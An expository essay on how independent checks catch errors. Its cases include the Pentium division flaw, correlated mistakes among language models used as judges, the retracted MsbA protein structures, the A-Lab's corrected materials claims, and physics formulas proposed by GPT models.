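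Nobody knows what caused the differences. Lam's team had kept a careful log to help others check the search, but by 2020 the code and data from both earlier searches were no longer available. The CRAY's memory errors probably didn't cause the differences, because the team had run all eight cases on VAX machines.

The conclusion still holds because it depends on covering every A2, not on the 1989 count being correct. The new certificates show that the 2020 list is complete and that none of its A2s, including the 8,040 in case 16, leads to a plane. Bright and his co-authors also confirmed the list's completeness with a slower method that did not rely on their way of removing duplicates.

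All three searches found nothing, but this alone would have been weak evidence, because a search that missed some cases would probably also find nothing. The A2 counts were a much better test, because a faulty program is unlikely to get 45 large numbers right.

Some of the argument still lacks a formal proof. Bright and colleagues relied on a 1974 theorem about which codewords a plane must contain, and on unverified scripts to generate the logical rules. They also produced certificates for the earlier searches. *Nonexistence Certificates for Ovals in a Projective Plane of Order Ten* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) covers the weight 12 search. As far as they knew, it was the first published repeat of that search, 37 years after Lam's team had asked for one.

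### The Pentium division flaw

Rerunning a calculation on the same computer revealed a random error on the CRAY, but it cannot reveal a flaw in a chip's design.

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, was adding up the reciprocals of the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. He used several personal computers, and in March he added one with Intel's new Pentium processor. In June, according to *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011), his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published value. He spent months looking for the cause, found a bug in his compiler, and rewrote much of his code.

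In October he noticed that the Pentium and an older 486 gave different sums for the twin primes below a trillion, a difference far too large to be rounding error. He traced it to one pair of primes and found that the Pentium calculated 1/824,633,702,441 incorrectly. The answer was wrong beyond the eighth significant figure (Cook, 2011, *Twin prime conjecture and the Pentium division bug*).

Nicely then changed one part of the system at a time. The error also appeared on a second Pentium with a different motherboard, and in a spreadsheet that did not use his compiler. It did not appear on a 486 with the same kind of connection between components, and it disappeared when he switched off the Pentium's arithmetic unit. A third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, had the same error.

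The worst known example, found by Tim Coe, is easier to see:

$$\frac{4195835}{3145727} = 1.333820449\ldots \quad \text{(correct)}$$

$$\frac{4195835}{3145727} = 1.333739068\ldots \quad \text{(flawed Pentium)}$$

The Pentium looked up part of each division in a table, and five of the table's cells were blank by mistake. Intel estimated that the flaw affected about one in nine billion random divisions. An Intel manager told Nicely that the company had already noticed the flaw in its own tests. Intel later set aside $475 million to replace the chips.

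Nicely's program had calculated every sum by two methods from the start, one using the processor's ordinary division and the other using very precise whole-number arithmetic. But the second method still relied on ordinary division in a few places, so the flaw affected both. Their results differed by less than the rounding error he expected, so comparing them did not reveal the problem, which came to light only with the use of a different processor.

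Even so, Nicely thought a wrong result on a Pentium was at least a thousand times more likely to come from software than from the chip. He recommended using different processors, operating systems and programs for important calculations.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Separately written programs can share mistakes. Engineers had to consider this in the 1980s because of N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

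*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption in 1986. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

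Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the results. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot to check for 180. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the shared mistakes.

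Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Suppose, for example, that 2% of inputs are hard, and that every program fails at random on half of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.5% of inputs, fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent, even though neither programmer copied from the other.

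The experiment involved short programs for a single task, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton, who argued that several versions can still be worth having even if they don't fail independently.

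### Language models that make the same mistakes

People now ask language models to check each other's answers, or take a vote among several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

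Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less independence than one would expect.

The percentages could overstate how alike the models are. Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the answer key, in which case good models would agree because they were right. Even so, a tempting wrong answer that fools one checker will often fool the next.

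Kim and colleagues also had some models mark other models' answers. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models, because they could not recognise right answers to questions they had got wrong.

Several studies in 2026 estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. *SynthAVE* (2026) gives the formula

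$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0, every vote counts in full. When it is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A unanimous verdict from this panel could therefore be wrong up to 15% of the time.

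*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that six leading models together were worth only about 1.9 independent votes on one benchmark. Errors by models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini. Adding five weaker open-weight models raised the total to about 3.8, but panels with more independent votes were not always more accurate.

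The odds rule shows what this costs. Suppose a check passes every sound result and a fraction p of unsound ones. If two such checks have errors with a correlation of ρ, the fraction of unsound results that pass both is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each check passes 1% of unsound results, one pass multiplies the odds that a result is sound by 100. Two passes multiply them by 10,000 if the checks are independent, but by only about 235 if their correlation is 0.42. If each check passes 20% of unsound results, the same correlation reduces the multiplier for two passes from 25 to about 9. Correlation reduces the multiplier more when the checks are good, because most of the benefit of a second good check comes from how rarely both would pass an unsound result by chance.

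Voting can even be less accurate than using one model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could tell which one from the votes.

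## Protein structures and new materials: laboratory claims tested by outsiders

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute in San Diego published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry substances across the membranes of bacteria. All of the structures were wrong, although they seemed to support one another. The group had processed the data for each with the same home-made program, which swapped two columns.

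MsbA attracted particular interest because it belongs to the ABC transporters, a large family of proteins, some of which pump antibiotics out of bacteria or chemotherapy drugs out of cancer cells. The five papers had 729 citations by the time Chang's group began to retract them, Gawrylewski reported in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

### How a swapped column produced a mirror image

To find a protein's structure, a crystallographer fires X-rays at a crystal of it, which scatters the beam into thousands of spots. The crystallographer needs both the strength of the wave at each spot and its phase (the point it has reached in its cycle) to calculate a map of the protein's electrons, but the detector records only the strength.

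One way to recover the phases is to soak heavy atoms, such as mercury, into the crystal. The spots (h, k, l) and (−h, −k, −l) would otherwise be equally strong, but heavy atoms make them slightly unequal. Crystallographers use the differences to locate the heavy atoms, then calculate the phases from their positions. When Chang's program converted the measured intensities into wave strengths, it swapped the values of each pair of opposite spots. If the strengths were 105 and 100, the difference became −5 instead of +5.

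The sizes of the differences fit two mirror-image arrangements of heavy atoms, so crystallographers try both. With correct data, the true arrangement usually gives a map that looks like a protein, while the other gives nonsense. Reversing the signs swaps these results, so the false arrangement gives a readable map of a mirror-image protein. Choosing the readable map, which is normally a sensible test, therefore selected the wrong arrangement.

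*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) tested whether this mistake could go unnoticed. Jeffrey took data from two other proteins, reversed the signs in a copy of each set, and ran both versions through standard software. For the first protein, one of the main quality scores was 73.5% with the correct data and 73.6% with the reversed data; for the second, it was 64.8% and 64.3%. A good score was therefore almost no evidence that a map was the right way round.

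A sharp enough map would have exposed the problem. The helices in proteins almost always wind to the right, so left-handed ones are a clear sign of a mirror image. Jeffrey could still see which way they wound at a resolution of 3.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and smaller numbers mean finer detail). At 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of Chang's first MsbA structure, this became very difficult because a helix looks much like a plain rod, which looks the same in a mirror.

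Chang's group built a protein model with the usual right-handed helices into the mirrored map. The map also had gaps where loops should have joined the helices, and the group connected some of the helices wrongly.

### Why the fit looked acceptable

Crystallographers measure how well a model fits the data with the R factor:

$$R = \frac{\sum \big|\,|F_{\text{obs}}| - |F_{\text{calc}}|\,\big|}{\sum |F_{\text{obs}}|}$$

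Here F_obs is the measured strength of a spot, F_calc is the strength calculated from the model, and the sums run over the spots. A perfect fit has an R factor of 0. A model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any data. To check for this, crystallographers set some spots aside, adjust the model to the rest, and calculate a "free R" from the ones they set aside.

The first MsbA model had a free R of 45%. Structures of similar resolution in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, averaged 33% and ranged up to 45%. Chang's group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal and replaced the single model with 16 overlapping copies that could shift separately, which gave them 16 times as many positions to adjust to the same measurements.

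The free R fell to 38%, but the ordinary R factor fell further, from 38% to 27%. The widening gap suggested that the model was fitting noise. Jeffrey points out that the fit improved because the atoms could move away from a wrong structure, not because the copies described real disorder.

The test spots weren't entirely independent of the fitting either. The smallest independent part of the crystal contained eight copies of the protein, which makes some spots related to each other. The group chose the test spots at random, so some of them were related to spots used in the fitting. In three of the five structures, the group also discarded the weakest measurements. Jeffrey shows that applying the same cutoff to the corrected MsbA structures removes up to 32% of the data and lowers the R factors by up to four percentage points.

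Chang and his colleagues published corrected structures in 2007, so it is possible to compare the scores:

| Structure | Free R, wrong | Free R, corrected | Gap from ordinary R, wrong | Gap from ordinary R, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsbA from *E. coli* | 38% | 31% | 11 | 3 |
| MsbA from *S. typhimurium* | 33% | 36% | 5 | 2 |
| EmrE with a bound molecule | 35% | 36% | 7 | 3 |
| EmrE alone | 35% | 36% | 3 | 2 |

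In three of the four cases, the wrong structure had the better free R. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the wrong models had many copies and the corrected ones did not, and the resolutions sometimes differed. The gap between the free R and the working R was a better warning because it was larger for the wrong structure in all four cases, though a gap of 3 points instead of 2 would hardly have alarmed a referee.

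### The structure that exposed the error

Other researchers had doubts early on. Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London told Gawrylewski that his group looked at the MsbA structure and "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* (Korkhov and Tate, 2009) reports that Chang's two X-ray structures of EmrE were completely different from one that another group had already obtained by electron microscopy in 2003. That work did not use Chang's program, so it could not have shared the error.

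The biochemical evidence also disagreed with Chang's structures, but for several years the structures were trusted more. Petsko (2007), in *And the second shall be first*, reports that some scientists could not publish results that contradicted the structures, and that he knew of at least one whose grant application failed for that reason.

In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Switzerland published the structure of Sav1866, a transporter from *Staphylococcus aureus* related to MsbA. Their data were much sharper than Chang's, with a resolution of 3.0 ångströms, and their model had a free R of about 27%, according to RCSB PDB's *Multidrug ABC transporter SAV1866*. Because the two proteins are different, a difference in shape did not by itself prove Chang wrong. But Petsko notes that the new structure, unlike Chang's, agreed with the body of evidence about the family.

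Chang then went back to his data and discovered the swapped columns, as Miller's *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006) recounts. On 22 December 2006, Chang, Roth and colleagues published *Retraction*, which withdrew three *Science* papers: the 2001 paper on MsbA from *E. coli* and two from 2005, one on MsbA and one on EmrE. Retractions of a 2003 paper on MsbA in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and a 2004 paper on EmrE in *PNAS* followed. In the *PNAS* notice, Ma and Chang explained that the program was not part of a conventional data-processing package. Jeffrey advises using such packages because many people have already tested them.

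The group published five papers in four years without noticing the mistake, although it collected new data to find the phases of each structure. The same program reversed the signs every time. Jeffrey thinks the earlier structures also influenced how the group interpreted the later maps.

Petsko argues that the only reliable test of a protein structure is whether it fits what is already known about the molecule. This test would have caught Chang's error, but it has to use facts that the builders didn't. Jeffrey compared one part of MsbA with the same part of HisP, a well-understood protein. For MsbA from *S. typhimurium*, the wrong structure matched HisP slightly better than the correct one did. Chang's group knew about the similarity before they built the model, which may have biased the result. The test would also count against a correct structure that contradicted a mistaken belief, so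 failing it seems better treated as a reason to investigate than as a final verdict.

### The A-Lab

Chang's program made a mistake in one step of an analysis that people carried out. In the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, software interprets the measurements and decides what to do next. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. They have since corrected the paper, and its title now ends with "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

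The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystals and their computed properties. The team chose compounds that the calculations predicted to be stable, or very nearly so, and that should not react with air. For each, a machine-learning model trained on published recipes looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of ingredients. A second model chose the temperature.

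Robots then mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern. A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so its pattern is a row of peaks instead of separate spots. Machine-learning models identified compounds that could have produced the peaks. Another program checked the result by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts models of the proposed crystals until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The refinement also estimated how much of each compound was present.

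The system counted an attempt as a success if the target made up more than half of the powder. Otherwise, an algorithm used the reactions observed so far to choose new ingredients. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, one route produced intermediate compounds that could release only 0.008 electronvolts per atom in forming the target. The algorithm found a route whose intermediates could release 0.077 electronvolts per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

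The reading of the pattern therefore determined whether an attempt counted as a success and whether the lab tried again. Szymanski and colleagues report that the A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target. If the software wrongly found the target in 10% of failed attempts, the chance of at least one false success in six failed attempts would be about 47%.

### What Leeman and colleagues found

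A group led by Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London went through the diffraction data and posted a preprint on 8 January 2024, less than six weeks after the A-Lab paper appeared. In the published version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they examined 43 products, the 41 from the automated run and two that the A-Lab team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. They concluded that none was new.

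Some of the automated fits were so poor that the fitted structures were meaningless. Other patterns matched known compounds, or mixtures of them, better than they matched the target. A smaller number of products were what the A-Lab team had claimed, but chemists already knew them. Three of these were published too recently to appear in the data used for the predictions.

The most common problem involved disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a mixed crystal in which either metal may occupy any metal position. In an ordered version, sodium and potassium would alternate in a regular pattern.

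The Materials Project contains only ordered crystals, because its calculations can't put a fraction of an atom in one position. It may therefore list a known disordered material as an ordered version that nobody has made. The A-Lab team had picked compounds marked as theoretical, meaning they were missing from the main database of known inorganic crystals. By that test, the ordered version would count as new even if the furnace then produced the known disordered material.

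### Two crystals with nearly the same pattern

The difference between an ordered and a disordered crystal can be very hard to see with X-rays. A row of evenly spaced atoms, half of them element A and half element B, gives a set of main peaks if the two elements are in random order. If they alternate, the main peaks are the same, but the arrangement repeats every two atoms, which adds extra peaks halfway between the main ones.

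At a main peak, the waves from A and B add together. At an extra peak they are exactly out of step, so only the difference between them remains. If A and B scatter with strengths f_A and f_B, the relative intensity of the extra peaks is

$$\frac{I_{\text{extra}}}{I_{\text{main}}} = \left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)^2.$$

X-rays scatter from electrons, so an atom's scattering strength is roughly proportional to its number of electrons. Sodium has 11 and potassium 19, which gives (8/30)², or about 7%. A peak of that size is usually easy to find. One of the A-Lab's original targets, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, contains chromium and iron, which have 24 and 26 electrons. The ratio is then (2/50)², or 0.16%, and ordinary noise or a trace of a by-product could easily hide a peak that small.

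If no extra peak is visible, the ordered and disordered models fit about equally well. The ordered model may even fit slightly better, because its lower symmetry gives the software more quantities to adjust. Leeman and colleagues recommend choosing the more symmetrical model unless the other fits meaningfully better.

Neutron diffraction could settle the question, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei and distinguish chromium from iron much more clearly than X-rays do. In the same imaginary row, the extra peaks in a neutron pattern would be about 20% as strong as the main ones, so their absence would be good evidence that the atoms were disordered.

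### The correction

In their formal reply, an *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues on the A-Lab team acknowledge that their claims of novelty were open to misinterpretation. They say they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Readers had good reason to think they meant new to science, since the original title used the phrase "novel materials".

The team also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed this work. The counts changed as follows:

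| | 2023 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Counted as made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |

They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ altogether because the training data had included it by mistake. X-rays alone cannot identify the four inconclusive compounds because their patterns are too similar to those of other known materials.

The reply concedes the main point about discovery, but a disagreement remains about what was in the powders. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues can therefore be right to call a product a known disordered material even if the paper is also right to count it among the 36 successes.

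The A-Lab team and the critics cannot both be right about a powder in which the critics found only a mixture of other known compounds. For all 36 successes, the team report that they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only when they included the target. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because it compares the target with alternatives. But it can rule out only the alternatives the team tried, and a known material they did not try could still explain some of the peaks.

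The correction also weakens the paper's broader conclusion that calculations can identify materials a laboratory can make. The team still cite the success rate, now 63%, as evidence for this, but it is weaker evidence if chemists had already made many of those materials in disordered form. The rate remains useful evidence about the recipes, since the models had no published recipe for any of the targets. Leeman and colleagues were themselves impressed that robots could carry out the whole cycle.

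### No certificate for a structure

Finding a structure takes a great deal of effort, but a simple program can calculate its diffraction pattern and compare it with the measurements. A match doesn't prove that the structure is correct, because many different structures can give the same pattern within the error of the measurements. A match is therefore weaker evidence than a certificate such as the factors 83 and 97 of 8,051, which anyone can confirm by multiplying them.

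A bad fit is much more informative. In 2015, *Nature* published a structure that supposedly showed two human proteins, CEACAM1 and TIM-3, bound together. *The science is in the data* recounts that two outside researchers, Sundberg and Almo, noticed that the structure fitted the data exceptionally badly. They also knew that CEACAM1 tends to pair with itself, so they downloaded the data from the Protein Data Bank, tried a pair of CEACAM1 molecules instead, and got a much better fit. The original group corrected the structure. Further work showed that the two proteins do bind, although the published structure was not evidence of this. TIM-3 had apparently broken down while the crystal was forming.

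A good fit to the data doesn't prove that a structure is correct, so somebody has to collect new data or have an expert look for other explanations of the old data. New data exposed the MsbA error after five years. Outsiders raised problems with the A-Lab's results in less than six weeks by reanalyzing the diffraction patterns, which was possible only because they had access to them. Some of the MsbA and EmrE entries in the Protein Data Bank gave the position of only one atom per amino acid. Jeffrey complains that this makes it much harder to judge a structure independently, and that even the corrected versions had this limitation.

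The choice of which data to publish also matters. An outsider who started with the wave strengths from Chang's program would have had the same swapped columns. Standard software would then have produced the same mirror image, with good scores, as it did in Jeffrey's test. To find the mistake, the outsider would have needed the intensities from before the conversion.

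## Physics equations proposed by language models

Theoretical physicists often work on equations for situations that no laboratory can create, so they have to check the equations by further calculation, whereas chemists can compare a proposed crystal structure with laboratory data. OpenAI's language models supplied the central equations of two recent papers. The paper about gluons has held up so far. The paper about nonlinear quantum mechanics passed peer review, but other physicists later objected that its equation tests for the wrong property.

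### A formula for gluons

A scattering amplitude is a number physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) works out a family of amplitudes for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Two of the five authors, Alexandru Lupsasca and Kevin Weil, work for OpenAI.

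A gluon's helicity, which is either positive or negative, describes which way it spins relative to its motion. According to a standard argument, the tree-level amplitude for four or more gluons is zero if exactly one of them has negative helicity. At tree level, physicists keep only the simplest diagrams of the interaction. The amplitude for n gluons contains n polarisation vectors, each of which must be multiplied by another polarisation vector or by a momentum. Physicists can choose their conventions so that the product of any two polarisation vectors is zero. Each vector must then be multiplied by a momentum, but each diagram provides at most n − 2 momenta, so the amplitude is zero.

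That choice involves dividing by numbers that measure how the negative gluon's momentum lines up with each of the others, so the argument breaks down if any of these numbers is zero. Guevara and colleagues studied the "half-collinear" case, in which the corresponding number is zero for every pair of gluons. They worked in Klein space because in ordinary spacetime, real momenta that meet this condition are parallel. Klein space is a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, so no collider could measure these amplitudes directly.

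The human authors calculated the amplitudes for three, four, five and six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon amplitude had 32 terms. They could not find a simple formula, and neither could the version of ChatGPT they tried in spring 2025, which "just fumbled", co-author Andrew Strominger told the Harvard Gazette in *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

GPT-5.2 Pro did better. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the model simplified the expressions for the case where one negative gluon decays into several positive ones, spotted a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

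$$A_{1\cdots n} = \prod_{m=2}^{n-1} \frac{s_{m,m+1} + s_{1,2\cdots m}}{2}$$

Each s is a sign, +1 or −1, so each factor is 1, 0 or −1. The formula leaves out some standard factors of the full amplitude.

In the formula, each outgoing gluon has a slope, which describes the direction of its momentum, and a positive weight. At each gap between neighbours in the list, the formula uses two changes in slope. The first is from the gluon just before the gap to the gluon just after it. The second is from the weighted average of all the gluons before the gap to the weighted average of all those after it. If the two changes have opposite signs at any gap, the amplitude is 0. Otherwise, it is −1 if the slope increases from one neighbour to the next an odd number of times, and 1 if it does so an even number of times.

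For example, three outgoing gluons might have equal weights and slopes of 0, 5 and 1. At the first gap, the neighbouring slopes rise from 0 to 5, and the average slopes on either side rise from 0 to 3. At the second, the neighbouring slopes fall from 5 to 1, and the averages fall from 2.5 to 1. The neighbours and averages change in the same direction at both gaps, and the change is upward at one of them, so the amplitude is −1. The four-gluon expression derived by hand, ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄), also gives −1.

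### From a pattern to a proof

A pattern that holds in four cases can easily fail in the fifth. When straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, and no three lines cross at the same place inside the circle, one, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The number of regions doubles four times, but a sixth point brings it to 31 instead of 32.

Each line adds one region and each crossing adds another. There is one line for every pair of points and one crossing for every set of four, so the number of regions is

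$$1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}.$$

For six points this is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. The formula happens to match 2^(n−1) up to n = 5, but not for any larger n. The gluon pattern was more convincing, because there was no obvious reason for a 32-term expression to collapse into a product of four factors, but it still needed a proof.

An internal OpenAI model worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The authors then spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper.

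The proof uses the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds amplitudes for many gluons out of those for fewer. The version used here splits the list of outgoing gluons into blocks in every possible way and adds up the contributions. A block of two or more gluons can contribute only if the two steps in the rule above go in opposite directions at every gap, which is impossible. If the product of the two steps at each gap is multiplied by the total weight on each side, the results add up to a multiple of the variance of the slopes, which is positive unless all the slopes are equal. At least one of the products must therefore be positive, and the steps agree at that gap. With slopes of 5, 6 and 0, for instance, the steps disagree at the first gap but agree at the second. Only the split into single gluons contributes, and it gives the formula.

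OpenAI called the model's work a "formal proof". In *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Huschenbeth (2026) noted that the company had not explained what this meant or what language the proof was in. The preprint presents the argument as ordinary mathematics, so a reader has to check it without a proof-checking kernel. The argument is short enough for a specialist to check this way.

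### Did the authors check it independently?

The hand calculations, the formula and the proof all depend on Guevara and colleagues' version of the recursion, so a mistake in it could have affected all three. Guevara and colleagues also tested for properties that any gluon amplitude should have, which could expose such a mistake.

One check is Weinberg's soft theorem. As a gluon's energy approaches zero, the amplitude should become the amplitude for the remaining gluons multiplied by a simple factor. The formula passes almost automatically for the last gluon in the list, because that simple factor is the last factor in the formula's product, but the test is harder for the other gluons.

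Another property follows from the fact that a photon-like particle does not interact with gluons. If such a particle replaces gluon 1, the amplitudes for all its possible places in the order must cancel out. Moving gluon 1 around the circle is equivalent to rotating the list of the others, so the earlier example gives:

| Slopes in order | Amplitude |
|---|---|
| 0, 5, 1 | −1 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 0 |

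The sum is zero, as it should be. The authors report that the recursion's solution passes both tests and three others, but they leave the details of that calculation for a later paper.

Some outside support comes from *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026), which starts from a calculation in a curved spacetime and obtains exactly the same four-gluon amplitude. It also finds that the amplitude vanishes for ordinary momenta, which agrees with the textbook argument. This is good evidence that the half-collinear amplitudes are real. It is much weaker evidence for the general formula, the part that came from GPT-5.2, because it checks only the four-gluon case, which the human authors had already calculated by hand.

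Other physicists' papers now treat the result as established. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) mentions the nonzero amplitudes as an exception to its proof that such amplitudes vanish, and *$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) uses the gluon amplitude as a starting point for a broader theory. Researchers who build on a result may notice an error in it, but they don't necessarily check it. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the idea to gravity, and OpenAI says GPT-5.2 helped with the extension.

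The result is good evidence that the models can simplify a long expression and prove a general formula. It is weaker evidence that they can find a worthwhile problem. Strominger chose this one, which he could state clearly but several physicists had failed to solve, and the human authors supplied the first four cases. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist whose comments OpenAI published, had long thought computers might be able to automate the search for simple formulas, and he considered this example especially well suited to AI.

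### Other tests for an equation

The simplest test is whether both sides of an equation have the same dimensions. An energy cannot equal a length, so an equation that sets one equal to the other must be wrong. The test cannot detect a wrong number, such as a missing factor of 2, or a wrong unit. Cornelio and colleagues recall that NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mix-up between pounds and newtons. Both are units of force, so the dimensions matched even though the numbers were wrong by a factor of about 4.4.

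Symmetries and known limits provide further tests. Suppose someone proposes this formula for the kinetic energy of a particle with mass m and speed v, where c is the speed of light:

$$K = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Suppose a language model proposes ½mv²/√(1 − v²/c²) as the kinetic energy of a particle with mass m and velocity v. This equation is wrong, but it passes several checks. It has the dimensions of energy, and it correctly gives the same answer if the particle reverses direction, reduces to ½mv² at low speeds, and grows without limit as v approaches c. The error appears when a value is calculated at 60% of the speed of light, where the equation gives 0.225mc² and relativity gives 0.25mc².

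A single number exposed the error because there was a trusted way to calculate the right answer. Physicists can do the same with two complicated expressions that are supposed to be equal, by evaluating both at random points. If the expressions are polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often a false match can occur. Suppose the difference between them is a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere, and someone chooses each variable independently and at random from a finite set S. Then

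$$P(\text{the difference is } 0) \le \frac{d}{|S|},$$

where |S| is the number of elements in S.

Suppose a model claims that (x + y)³ = x³ + y³ + 3xy. The last term should be 3xy(x + y), so the two sides differ by 3xy(x + y − 1). The formula holds whenever x = 0 or y = 0, so a tester who picks those values because they are easy will miss the error. With x = 2 and y = 3, the left side is 125 and the right side is 53. If the tester picks x and y at random from the whole numbers 0 to 999, the chance of a false match is at most 3/1,000, because the difference has degree 3. The two sides actually agree for 1,999 of the million possible pairs, or about 0.2%. For two independent random tests, the bound falls to 9 in a million.

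The lemma needs exact arithmetic and does not cover the gluon formula, which jumps between −1, 0 and 1. Two such formulas might differ only in a small region that random points rarely hit. Testing the formula for six gluons also cannot rule out that it fails for seven, which is why the proof matters.

### Hsu's paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics

In ordinary quantum mechanics, the rule for how a system changes does not depend on the system's state. Physicists call such a theory linear. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed nonlinear versions, in which the rule does depend on the state. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (*Physics Letters B*, 2025), Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, asked whether such theories are compatible with relativity. He credited the central idea to GPT-5.

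Relativity does not single out one way of slicing spacetime into successive moments, so a theory's predictions should not depend on the slicing. The idea from GPT-5 was to use the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation, which describes how a quantum state changes when someone pushes one point of a slice slightly forward in time. If x and y are too far apart for light to travel between them, pushing the slice forward at x and then at y should give the same result as doing it in the opposite order. Hsu found that this requires

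$$[\hat{H}_x, \hat{N}_y] + [\hat{N}_x, \hat{H}_y] + [\hat{N}_x, \hat{N}_y] + i\hbar\,(\delta_y \hat{N}_x - \delta_x \hat{N}_y) = 0.$$

Here H is the ordinary rule and N is the nonlinear addition. A bracket [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero if the order of A and B makes no difference. The last part measures how much a push at one point changes the nonlinear rule at the other. Hsu concluded that nonlinear theories violate this condition.

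#### The objection

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the condition tests whether a theory is local, not whether it is linear. In a local theory, the rule at each point involves only what is there. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, compared simple examples of each kind:

| | Local | Nonlocal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
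| Nonlinear | Passes | Fails |

Making a theory nonlinear does not change the result. Hsu's calculation showed that a local theory of Weinberg's type passes the check if operations at distant points can be done in either order with the same outcome. Hsu then argued that nonlinear evolution would destroy this property, so the theory would fail.

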